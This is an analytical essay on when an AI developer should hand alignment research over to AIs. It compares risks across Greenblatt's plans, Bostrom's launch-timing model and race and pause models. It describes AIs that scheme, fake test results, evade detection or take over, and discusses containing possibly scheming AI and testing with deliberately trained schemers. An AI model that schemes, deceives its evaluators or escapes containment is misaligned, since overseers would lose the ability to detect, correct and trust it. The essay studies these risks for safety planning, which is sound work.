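Waiting carries its own risk, and the handoff may still fail when it comes. If *w* is the chance of catastrophe during the wait and *h* is the chance that the later handoff ends in one, the total risk is

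w + (1 − w) × h

Suppose that a handoff today carries a 15% risk and that waiting carries a 4% risk of its own. With these invented figures, waiting is safer only if it brings the risk of the later handoff below about 11.5%. If the later handoff is as risky as today's, waiting raises the total risk to 18.4%.

### Who should get the remaining time?

In the Redwood Research post on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt simplifies the question by assuming that a developer has to hand over to AIs by a fixed date. The developer can spend the time before that date preparing the handoff, or hand over early and leave some of that time for the AIs, which will need it to align their successors and deal with rivals. The developer should keep preparing as long as another month of preparation would reduce the risk more than giving the AIs that month would.

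How much time the AIs need depends on how much work it takes to keep their successors aligned, beyond the work of making them more capable. It might take very little if people had already found methods that work at every level of capability, or it might take many times the work of improving capabilities. The AIs could also gain time, for example by negotiating with rivals or sharing safety methods with them.

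Greenblatt guesses that if the AIs start out aligned and competent enough, they would have a better than 90% chance of coping with a lead of only about a month. People should therefore use most of the lead for preparation. But the estimate leaves out the chance that the AIs were unfit to take over in the first place, so it isn't the overall chance that a handoff succeeds.

A month might also be more useful than it seems. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raises the possibility that AIs would slow things down once they were in charge, although people usually expect the opposite. But the company would have to let them, and Greenblatt worries that executives might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no such risk.

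Some problems don't justify much delay. If people would notice a failure before it did serious harm, Greenblatt thinks they could let the AIs start work, continue their own work in parallel, and then decide whether the handoff was worthwhile. Scheming is different because the AI would try to keep people from noticing.

### When there is no time to prepare properly

If a developer is in a great hurry and can't get more time, Greenblatt thinks its best remaining option is probably full deference to AIs that are only just capable enough for the job. Greenblatt also says that this would carry huge risks and that more time would be "highly preferable". These views are consistent, because a rushed handoff may be better than anything else the developer could do in the next few months and still be much worse than a handoff after several years of preparation.

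A few extra years would make testing much easier. People would have to find out how AIs behave on long projects that no one can easily check, and Greenblatt expects this to be "a huge mess" if they have only a few months. Much of the work depends on human judgement, so AI can't speed it up much until people are ready to rely on AI's judgement instead.

The best time to slow down also depends on how long the developer can delay. If the delay can last only a few months, Greenblatt would spend more of it at the highest level of capability that people can make reasonably safe, where AI can help most. If it can last about ten years, he would slow down somewhat along the way, spend part of the time just before the handoff, and leave some for the AIs. With decades, people could slow progress throughout, or pause immediately and try routes such as brain emulation.

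### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much time political support would provide for safety work. Plan A assumes ten years, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C a leading company with two to nine months. The alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and Larsen wrote to accompany *AI 2040* is for Plan C, with the range widened to between one and twelve months. It has four phases:

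| Phase | When it starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already started | The company develops safety methods while its AI is too weak to threaten humanity directly |
| Mitigation | AI makes research labour about three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a senior research engineer's job | The company contains AI that might be scheming and gets as much safety work from it as possible |
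| Pause | AI is capable enough for a handoff | The company stops making its AI more capable in general and uses most of its lead to make it trustworthy |
| After the handoff | People hand over | The AIs align their successors and deal with competitors |

The second phase may be close at the leading companies, or may already have begun.

Two levels of AI capability determine when to pause. The first, which Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, is the lowest at which an aligned AI could do all the work required after a handoff, perhaps with some narrow improvements. The second, Max-C, is the highest at which people can still contain a hostile AI without sacrificing too much. Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to be higher than Min-H but aren't sure.

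By default, the company pauses at Min-H. If it paused much earlier, it would use up its lead while its AI was less helpful with safety research. If it continued past Min-H, its AI would be harder to contain, more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. A more capable AI might not speed up the preparation much, because people would still have to understand its research before relying on it.

Greenblatt makes a similar point about speed after the handoff. A more capable AI might work 500 times as fast as people rather than 20 times, but the bottleneck is the work people must do beforehand to make the handoff safe, which would take at least a few months.

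The company might pause earlier if it had an unusually long lead, or if it expected to lose the ability to contain its AI before reaching Min-H. But in the second case, Greenblatt and Larsen would probably accept some extra danger on the way to Min-H to keep more time for preparing the handoff there. The company might also continue past Min-H if it had very reliable ways to contain its AI or prevent scheming, or if it needed more capable AI for an alternative to a handoff.

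It may be hard to tell when an AI has reached Min-H. Larsen's 80% range for how much such an AI would speed up AI research is 5 to 100 times, so a company could stop far too early or far too late. Greenblatt and Larsen say that misaligned AI taking over is arguably the most likely outcome of the plan, and they recommend the plan only for a company that can't get more time.

### Dividing a six-month lead

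Suppose a company reaches Min-H with a six-month lead. If it hands over immediately, there is a 50% chance that its AIs are unfit to take over. Each month of preparation reduces the remaining chance by a fifth. Fit AIs have a 10% chance of failing if they get one month, in line with Greenblatt's guess. Each further month divides that chance by four, and having no time raises it to 40%. Apart from the 10%, these figures are invented.

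| Months of preparation | Months left for the AIs | Chance the AIs are unfit | Chance that fit AIs run out of time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 50% | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 26% | 0.6% | 26% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 5 | 1 | 16% | 10% | 25% |
| 6 | 0 | 13% | 40% | 48% |

The company does best by preparing for about four months. A fifth month would make the AIs about 4 percentage points less likely to be unfit, but 7.5 points more likely to run out of time.

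Under the same assumptions, the company could reduce the total risk to about 7% with a twelve-month lead. With a one-month lead, it should hand over almost immediately, at a risk of about 55%. It would have good reason to do this only if all its other options were worse.

The company might use the four months like this, though in practice the stages would overlap:

1. **Six weeks looking for scheming.** The company does this first because a scheming AI could fake its results on all the later tests.
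2. **Eight weeks building tests and improving the AI.** Researchers test the AI's judgement on work that is hard to check, retrain it, and test it again.
3. **Three weeks on a final check.** They use tests that played no part in the retraining, and give the AI a long project as a trial run.

Greenblatt suggests a trial lasting a fifth as long as the AIs would have after the handoff, so the trial here would last 12 days. An AI that worked 50 times as fast as a person could do about 20 months of work in that time. But for messy conceptual projects, Greenblatt thinks people might need many months or even years to check work that would have taken them years to do, and regards this as the main difficulty.

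The company would also have to revise the schedule as it learned more. It should pause for longer if it finds signs of scheming, and for less time if a rival is catching up faster than expected. If both happen at once, it will have reasons both to lengthen the pause and to shorten it.

### What people can gain by waiting

The most direct gain is better tests. For example, Greenblatt suggests asking an AI to reproduce unpublished research from safety organisations, so that it can't have seen the answers in its training data. Researchers could also give an AI weaker supervision than they can provide, then use their best methods to see how much worse it behaves. If they repeated this with longer and harder tasks, they could estimate how it would behave on work that they can't supervise at all. Ideally, they could plot the results on a graph, but Greenblatt doubts that the measurements will be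 that clean.

*“Endgame safety” for AGI* argues that conceptual research is especially likely to take years, however many people work on it, and that reaching broad agreement may take years more. Evolution and plate tectonics seem to have become fully accepted only after some of their opponents had died. AIs that think 50 times as fast as people might shorten the research, but they couldn't speed up human agreement nearly as much. So the delay has to be longer if governments or the public must be convinced that a handoff is safe than if a company's leaders decide alone.

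Plan A would allow more of this work. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that it may be very hard to make AIs philosophically competent enough for a handoff, but hopes that many people will make progress on this if they can work with roughly human-level AIs for years. A company following Plan C would have only its own staff and a few months for this work.

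Waiting also gives people a chance to discover that their AI is dangerous. If a company catches its AI scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen think it should reconsider how it uses the AI, tell the public, and keep records that outsiders can verify. It could also use the evidence to argue for an international slowdown. If the company just trains the AI not to repeat what it did, the AI might get better at avoiding detection. Greenblatt and Larsen also think governments might fail to act even on good evidence, and companies might then keep using AIs that are probably scheming.

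People who haven't yet handed over alignment research can still decide not to. A rival might run into difficulties, governments might agree to a slowdown, or someone might find a better approach to alignment. A company that hands over to a scheming AI in the first month loses these chances. Waiting until the sixth month would give it five more months in which something could change its plans. Greenblatt thinks the alternatives to deference are less likely to be workable, but the possibility of a change is still a reason not to hand over earlier than the schedule requires.

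### What waiting can cost

A delay may let a less careful rival catch up and hand over alignment research first. An enforced slowdown greatly reduces this risk while it lasts.

A company can also come to rely on AI more than it planned while it waits, even if it has stopped making its AI more capable. If researchers leave most of the testing to AI, the company may already be deferring to the AI on whether the AI is ready for the handoff.

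If capabilities keep rising during the delay, the AI gets harder to judge, and tests that were good enough at the start may not be good enough at the end. A company that waits too long may have an AI that can't finish the remaining work before a rival catches up. The company may then train a more capable AI to work faster, but this uses up more of its lead and leaves even less time to test a system that needs more testing.

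Greenblatt thinks that if people were certain the handoff would go well, the lives AI might have saved during a delay would be a reason to hand over promptly. But Greenblatt also thinks people are unlikely to have good grounds for such certainty.

### How "not yet" can become "never"

A delay makes the handoff safer only if something relevant improves, such as the AI itself or people's ability to judge it. In the six-month example, four months of preparation that had no effect would raise the total risk from 50% to 51%. The risk from repeated delays accumulates. If a handoff with a 15% risk gets no safer and each delay carries a 4% risk, the total risk after five delays is 31%.

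People therefore need to measure whether the delay is working. They could check whether newer tests can identify models that were deliberately trained to be misaligned, which standard evaluations recently failed to do. For example, outsiders could secretly train 20 models to scheme and mix them with 20 honest ones. The company could hand over alignment research only if its tests caught at least 19 of the schemers and wrongly flagged no more than one honest model. Tests that catch 80% of schemers on average would have about a 7% chance of catching 19 or more.

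Passing this test wouldn't be enough by itself. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that models trained to act like schemers may be very different from an AI that learned to scheme without anyone intending it. Greenblatt is also very uncertain how to estimate the overall chance that a handoff would go well. But a company that still failed the test after a year would know it had made too little progress on one thing it needs.

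Without a stated condition, people can always justify another delay, because some doubt about the AI will always remain. There is also a political reason to keep postponing. Greenblatt points out that handing over to AI sounds scarier than training a more powerful model.

If governments keep capabilities from rising, this open-ended delay is an indefinite pause, and its risk depends on how long the restrictions can last. If no one does, capabilities keep rising and the delay probably ends in the unplanned handoff that Greenblatt and Larsen predict. Anyone who uses "not yet" as a baseline without saying what would change the answer is therefore using one of these two scenarios as the baseline.

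A usable condition specifies what the company will measure, what result is good enough, who decides whether it has been met, and when. Greenblatt expects that as time runs out, a handoff will become the best remaining option at higher levels of risk, so a company that fails its tests just as a rival catches up will be tempted to lower its standards. Before the delay begins, the company therefore also needs to say whether, if it fails, it would hand over anyway, let the rival overtake it, or ask the government to intervene.

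## What do published risk estimates assume would happen otherwise?

A company that fails its own tests just as a rival catches up has to compare several dangerous options. Published risk figures vary widely, but they conflict much less than they appear to, because they concern different decisions and assume different things about what would happen otherwise. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover as low as 7% in one scenario and as high as 75% in another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence could be worthwhile even at a 97% risk of extinction.

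### Greenblatt's five plans

In the 2025 post that sorts strategies into lettered plans, Greenblatt also estimates the risk of AI takeover under each plan. The post adds a Plan E, in which almost no one tries to prevent a takeover. According to a published abstract of the post, the estimates range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets | Risk of AI takeover |
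|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | In between |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | In between |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the computing power | In between |
| E | Almost no one | Almost nothing | 75% |

Plan C aims for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, and the small team in Plan D also prepares for one, so the table doesn't compare handing over with refusing to.

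A company can't choose Plan A on its own, because that plan needs governments to act. If the leading company decides against Plan C, the likely result is Plan D or E. If a handoff under Plan C carried a 30% risk (an invented figure), its risk would be 45 percentage points lower than Plan E's and 23 points higher than Plan A's. The comparison with Plan E is more useful to the company's executives, and the comparison with Plan A is more useful to a government that could bring that plan about.

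According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a company following Plan C would sometimes go ahead despite substantial risk because the risks from outside the project are higher. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider having the company drop out of the race and offer its safety methods to whichever rival hands over to AI, which they call "self-immolation". They find it plausible that people will later see this as the obviously moral choice. A company might object that its rivals wouldn't use the methods properly, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this argument may be self-serving.

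The 68-point gap between Plans A and E may not measure how much cooperation itself would reduce the risk. Governments that managed to cooperate for ten years would probably be more competent in other ways too, which would make cooperation look more effective than it is. But they might cooperate only after seeing frightening evidence that alignment was hard. Plan A would then happen mostly when the risk was already higher, and the gap would understate the effect of cooperation.

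The safest plan may not be the best one to work on. On these figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. Whether that is a good use of effort depends on how hard it is to do. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies make the most difference.

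Overall risk estimates are harder to use than estimates for a single plan. A summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) gives Greenblatt's chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 as roughly 35–40%. This figure combines good and bad scenarios, weighted by likelihood, so it can't be used as either the risk of a handoff or the risk of refusing one when comparing the two.

### Launching superintelligence now or never

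In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence if they care about how long and how well they live. This is a different decision from handing over alignment research, which could happen well before any launch.

In the simplest version, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

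If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of exactly 97%, people could expect 42 more years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would have otherwise.

The threshold is this high because everyone now alive would also die in the baseline, only later. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. Someone who counted only loss of control or extinction would leave out those deaths and find a launch with a 97% risk far worse than never launching.

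The threshold also depends on how much people would gain. It would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. It also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. At Bostrom's medium discount rate, which values each year of life 3% less than the year before, the threshold is about 44%, even if a successful launch lets people live for 1,400 years.

### What if people can wait?

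Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while safety research makes it less dangerous. Delay has a cost because people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, the average person's expected remaining life with a launch after *t* years is

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The first part of the formula covers the years people live while they wait, and the second covers the years after the launch, which people get only if they survive both the wait and the launch.

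Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. After that, people lose more by waiting another year than they gain from a safer launch. If the risk is already below 19%, it is best to launch immediately.

These are some of the best delays in Bostrom's results, before any discounting:

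| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

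Delays are longest when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If research reduces the risk very quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it doesn't reduce the risk at all, they gain nothing by waiting.

One case from the table shows how much the alternative matters. Suppose that the starting risk is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year:

- If no one ever launches superintelligence, the average person lives another 40 years.
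- If someone launches it now, the average is 700 years.
- If someone launches it in 9.4 years, the average is about 910 years.

Launching now is therefore 660 years better than never launching and 210 years worse than waiting. About a fifth of people now alive would die during the wait, but the risk from launching would fall from 50% to 19%. Anyone who uses the 97% threshold to argue against a delay is relying on a comparison that left out delay.

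Bostrom also considers a more realistic case in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system and perhaps use it to help them. In one scenario, research cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is then about 16 months if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and about six years if it is 80% or more. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

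AI could already be doing much of the alignment research during this pause. So people who accept Bostrom's case for delaying the launch still have to decide whether to hand over to AI the research that makes the launch safer.

The best length for the pause also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If other medical advances had already reduced death rates to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause in this scenario would rise from 16 months to about six years at a starting risk of 50%. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be almost 15 years.

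Bostrom finds that when people don't know the risk but can test for it, they do better with a rule that bases the launch date on the test results than with a fixed date. Under such a rule, they launch earlier if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly, but people are still better off because they spend less time delaying systems that are probably safe. These gains require decision-makers who are willing to act on the results.

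### Who counts in Bostrom's calculation?

Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This choice makes a large difference. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction.

A small change to the calculation shows why. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year (an invented figure). With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is less than 1%. Individual deaths no longer count against waiting, so there is much less reason to hurry.

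In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent, although Bostrom is one of the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI. He objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and that it measures people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

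Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that no one should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy is weak here because a patient who agrees to an operation doesn't endanger those who refuse it, while a failed launch could kill even people who never wanted to take the risk.

Häggström points out that Bostrom's model sometimes favours an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress. If research cut the risk by 10% a year, the best delay would be about 15 years.

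Another critic pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill just under 97% of people would pass the calculation if the rest lived for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though average life expectancy would rise. Exposing everyone to an equal risk of death would be fairer, but the formula gives the same result for both cases.

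In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to critics who had raised some of the same points as Häggström:

- **On counting only existing people:** Bostrom wouldn't argue that this is the correct moral view, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible one and is therefore worth working out separately.
- **On people's other preferences:** People who want their children to have long lives have a reason to prefer a later launch, but people who want their parents to survive have a reason to prefer an earlier one. Bostrom accepted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.
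- **On who decides:** The patient makes the final decision about surgery, and an analysis of the trade-offs can still inform that decision.
- **On misuse:** A critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, despite its statement that it doesn't support any particular policy. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

These replies justify the calculation as a study of one moral view. Before it could be a reason to launch superintelligence, someone would still have to show that the interests of people now alive should decide the matter.

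### Carlsmith's race between two countries

In Bostrom's basic model, people can simply choose the launch date. In Carlsmith's example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence, so the risk each one faces also depends on what the other does. Carlsmith supposes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes, because both then have more time for safety research.

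If your country would win any race it entered, the risks are:

| What the rival does | Risk if you rush | Risk if you hold back | Risk difference from rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| Holds back | 50% | 10% | +40 points |

The country's own project has the same 50% risk in both rows. Rushing makes extinction less likely if the rival would rush anyway, and much more likely if the rival would have held back.

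A government won't know for certain what its rival will do. If *q* is the chance that the rival rushes regardless, holding back carries a risk of

60% × q + 10% × (1 − q)

This is below 50% as long as *q* is below 80%. A government that cared only about avoiding extinction should therefore hold back even if it thought its rival would probably rush. The threshold depends on the invented figures, but the example shows that suspecting the other side will rush isn't always a good enough reason to rush.

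Carlsmith uses the example to question the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other no matter what the other does. In the example, each side does better by holding back if the other does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but are tempted to chase a hare alone. The two countries could settle into either restraint or a race, and they will race if each assumes the other will.

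Racing could be even less attractive than the table suggests. If the two countries might fail at alignment for different reasons, a second project adds to the danger from the first. Carlsmith points out that holding back could then be better even if the rival is rushing.

But governments also care about who would be in charge afterwards. Suppose a government scores a world it leads as 1, and both extinction and a world led by its rival as 0. It scores a world in which both held back as halfway between the two led worlds, at 0.5. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It would therefore rush, even though this raised the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%. If it scored a world led by its rival above about 0.11, it would do better to hold back.

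Carlsmith also warns that some leaders may not believe AI is dangerous. Such leaders would rush regardless of what the other side did, and might not want an agreement. The 10% baseline is available only if both governments take the risk seriously or something, such as a verifiable agreement, forces them to act as if they did.

### How much weight can these numbers bear?

These figures are all estimates or assumptions, because no one has observed enough handoffs or launches to measure how often they fail. Greenblatt's percentages are one expert's judgement. Carlsmith made up the figures for the two countries to explain their incentives. Bostrom's precise-looking delays come from a model whose starting risks run from 1% to 99%, and he says some of the values may be unrealistically extreme.

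Comparisons within one set of estimates are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves. If Greenblatt is too pessimistic about alignment, his figures for Plans A and E may both be too high, but Plan A could still be much safer than Plan E. Comparisons between authors are much less reliable. Subtracting Greenblatt's 7% from Carlsmith's 50% would compare a judgement about AI takeover with an invented chance of extinction.

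People can still use these methods with their own figures, but the answer may change a lot. In Bostrom's basic model, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone who thinks the starting risk is 50% should wait more than nine years, while someone who thinks it is 20% should wait eight months.

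## How does one handoff look against each alternative?

Applying the same figures to every alternative shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. The figures are all invented except the background risk of 0.1% a year, which comes from Carlsmith. That is roughly 10% over a century, which Carlsmith rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. Some alternatives take years, so "catastrophe" here means loss of control or any other disaster on the same scale.

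Suppose a company hands alignment research over to its AIs today. There is a 15% chance that the handoff fails, for example because the AIs are scheming. If it succeeds, there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe from other sources, such as a rival's AI that the company's AIs fail to stop. The total risk is

1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 19.25%

The last column of the table gives the risk difference in percentage points, which is negative where the handoff is safer.

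| What happens instead | Calculation | Risk | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research at human pace while AI advances | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% | 41% | −21.75 |
| One developer stops alone and a less careful one hands off | 30% | 30% | −10.75 |
| Governments pause AI worldwide for ten years | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ × (1 − 0.3 × 41% − 0.7 × 5%) | 16.6% | +2.6 |
| AI gives only narrow assistance | 1 − 0.96 × (1 − 0.4 × 30%) | 15.5% | +3.7 |
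| The company hands off a year later | 1 − 0.98 × 0.91 × 0.95 | 15.3% | +4.0 |

### The five alternatives

**Human-paced research.** People have a 20% chance of finishing before someone builds superintelligence. The risk is 5% if they finish, and 50% if someone builds it without knowing how to make it safe. The total risk is 41%, nearly all of it from running out of time. People would need a 68% chance of finishing for this course to be as safe as the handoff.

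If the company stops alone, it avoids causing a catastrophe itself, but everyone still faces the 30% risk from its rival's handoff. It could share its safety methods with the rival, but stopping would be safer than handing off only if those methods cut the rival's risk by more than a third.

A brief pause may reduce the risk even if only the leading developer stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country whose rival is six months behind and gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the rival soon has little left to copy, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap. With Gan's illustrative inputs, the risk of global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for those 12 months, and 27% if both pause.

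These results assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from both. If it can, a two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, but if the rival's development continues to the end regardless, the risk is 79%. The 5% in the handoff calculation similarly depends on the company's AIs being able to restrain its rivals. If they couldn't, and the other sources carried a 30% risk, the handoff's total risk would be 40.5%, almost as high as for human-paced research.

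**A ten-year pause** carries a background risk of about 1% over the decade. The pause has a 30% chance of collapsing, which would return people to the first row and its 41% risk. If it holds, a 5% risk remains, including the risk from whatever people do when it ends.

A pause could also go wrong without collapsing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work into military programmes, and that badly designed rules could take up researchers' time without reducing the danger. If a pause lasted but still left a risk above about 9%, the handoff would be safer.

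The calculation also leaves out the risk from AI already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of moving to a stronger model from the risk of operating the current one. The operating risk continues every month during a pause. If it and the background risk together exceeded about 0.4% a year, the handoff would be safer than the pause.

Under **narrow assistance**, there is a 4% chance that people miss a serious failure in the AI's work. There is also a 40% chance that checking the work slows the company so much that a rival whose own risk is 30% overtakes it. The 4% applies only if people judge the work for themselves, rather than relying on an AI's briefings to make every decision, which a commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* called an "epistemic handoff".

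This result is also fragile because the handoff calculation includes a 5% risk from other sources even after the AIs have done their job, while the narrow-assistance calculation counts no outside danger except the rival. Carlsmith wouldn't be surprised if the years after people build a safe superintelligence were still dangerous in other ways. Adding the same 5% to the narrow-assistance calculation raises its risk to 19.7%, which makes the handoff half a percentage point safer.

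**A later handoff.** Waiting a year carries a 2% risk but reduces the chance of a failed handoff from 15% to 9%. The wait is worthwhile if it brings that chance below about 13%. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual pace removes 64% of the danger from later systems, which would bring 15% down to about 6%. But Gan fitted this rate to the AI Futures Project's judgements, because no one has measured how much danger a year of research removes.

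### How reliable does the pause have to be?

The pause is safer than the handoff only if it is fairly likely to last.

| Chance that the pause collapses within ten years | Equivalent chance each year | Risk with the pause | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9.5% | +9.7 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 16.6% | +2.6 |
| About 37% | About 4.5% | 19.25% | 0 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 23.8% | −4.5 |

Two people could therefore disagree about the handoff only because one expects a 3% yearly chance of collapse and the other expects 6%. The AI Futures Project expects a complete shutdown to collapse within about a decade, which would put it near or beyond the bottom of the table.

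Gan's model gives a reason to expect agreements to weaken with time. In the model, two countries freeze their AI but keep adding computing power. If the weaker country starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI. If it starts after two years, it has more computing power and needs only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it needs more intensive monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement.

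With Gan's inputs, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until nearly the end of a three-year pause, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also stopped countries from building data centres could avoid this problem.

The risk after a collapse is uncertain too. Research done during the pause might still be useful afterwards. If it cut that risk from 41% to 25%, the pause would be safer than the handoff unless its chance of collapsing exceeded 67%. But if a build-up of chips raised the risk in the new race to 60%, the break-even point would fall to 24%.

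### When the baseline stops mattering

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the handoff fails. The total risk becomes

1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 43%

This risk is higher than that of any alternative in the first table, so the company should refuse the handoff whichever baseline it uses. If the other figures stay the same, the handoff is safer than all five alternatives when its chance of failing is below about 11%, and more dangerous than all five when that chance is above about 38%. The choice of baseline affects the decision only between those limits.

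But the other figures may change too, depending on why the handoff looks worse. If the company has found a fault in its own AI, its rivals' systems may be no more dangerous than before. If it has learned that alignment is harder than anyone thought, they are probably more dangerous too. In the last column below, which covers this second case, the risk from the rival's handoff doubles to 60%, and the risk of building superintelligence with the research unfinished rises from 50% to 80%. In both columns where the handoff's risk is 40%, waiting a year removes the same share of that risk as before, leaving 24%.

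| Alternative | Original difference (15% failure) | 40% failure, only this AI is worse | 40% failure, alignment is harder for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-paced research | −21.75 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Stopping alone | −10.75 | +13.0 | −17.0 |
| Ten-year pause | +2.6 | +26.4 | +19.2 |
| Narrow assistance | +3.7 | +27.5 | +16.0 |
| Handoff a year later | +4.0 | +13.8 | +13.8 |

If only this AI is worse, the company should refuse the handoff whichever alternative it faces. If alignment is harder for everyone, the handoff is still safer than the first two alternatives and more dangerous than the other three, as it was at 15%. The choice of baseline therefore matters just as much in this second case, even though the handoff is more dangerous than before.

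### Failures that happen together

Most of these calculations multiply probabilities as if the failures were independent. This matters little for the handoff itself, because the total must be between 15% and 20% no matter how the 15% and the 5% are related.

A shared weakness matters much more when people rely on several safeguards to back each other up, because it can defeat them all, just as one wrong theory could undermine ten reassuring studies. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many could fail under the same conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

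Suppose the company reached its 4% figure for narrow assistance by assuming that the AI's work contains a dangerous flaw and that two independent checks each have a 20% chance of missing it. If both checks miss the same flaws, the true figure is 20%. The total risk of narrow assistance then rises from 15.5% to 29.6%, and the handoff goes from 4 points more dangerous to about 10 points safer.

Shared failures have the opposite effect on a chain of successors, where one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the handoff covers four generations of AI, each with a 4% chance of wrongly approving the next. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 15%. If all four would have the same cause, it could be as low as 4%. But Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to check as AI improves, so the chance of a mistake may rise with each generation.

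### Decisions people can't take back

A single probability also leaves out what people might learn before they have to decide. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on work that AI can't easily take over, cites a 1974 result by the economists Arrow and Fisher that keeping a choice open has value of its own when the decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Comparing only the expected results of acting now omits that value.

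Suppose the 15% is an average of two possibilities. There is an 80% chance that the AI is sound, with a 5% chance that the handoff fails, and a 20% chance that it is badly flawed, with a 55% chance that the handoff fails. A year of testing would reveal which is true but wouldn't make the AI any safer. The company would then hand over to the AI if it was sound, or use narrow assistance if it was flawed. The total risk, including the 2% from waiting, is 12.7%, compared with 19.25% for handing over immediately.

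Even if the only fallback were human-paced research at a 41% risk, waiting would reduce the total risk to 17.7%. But if a flawed AI can pass the tests, as a schemer might, the company could wait a year and still hand alignment research over to it.

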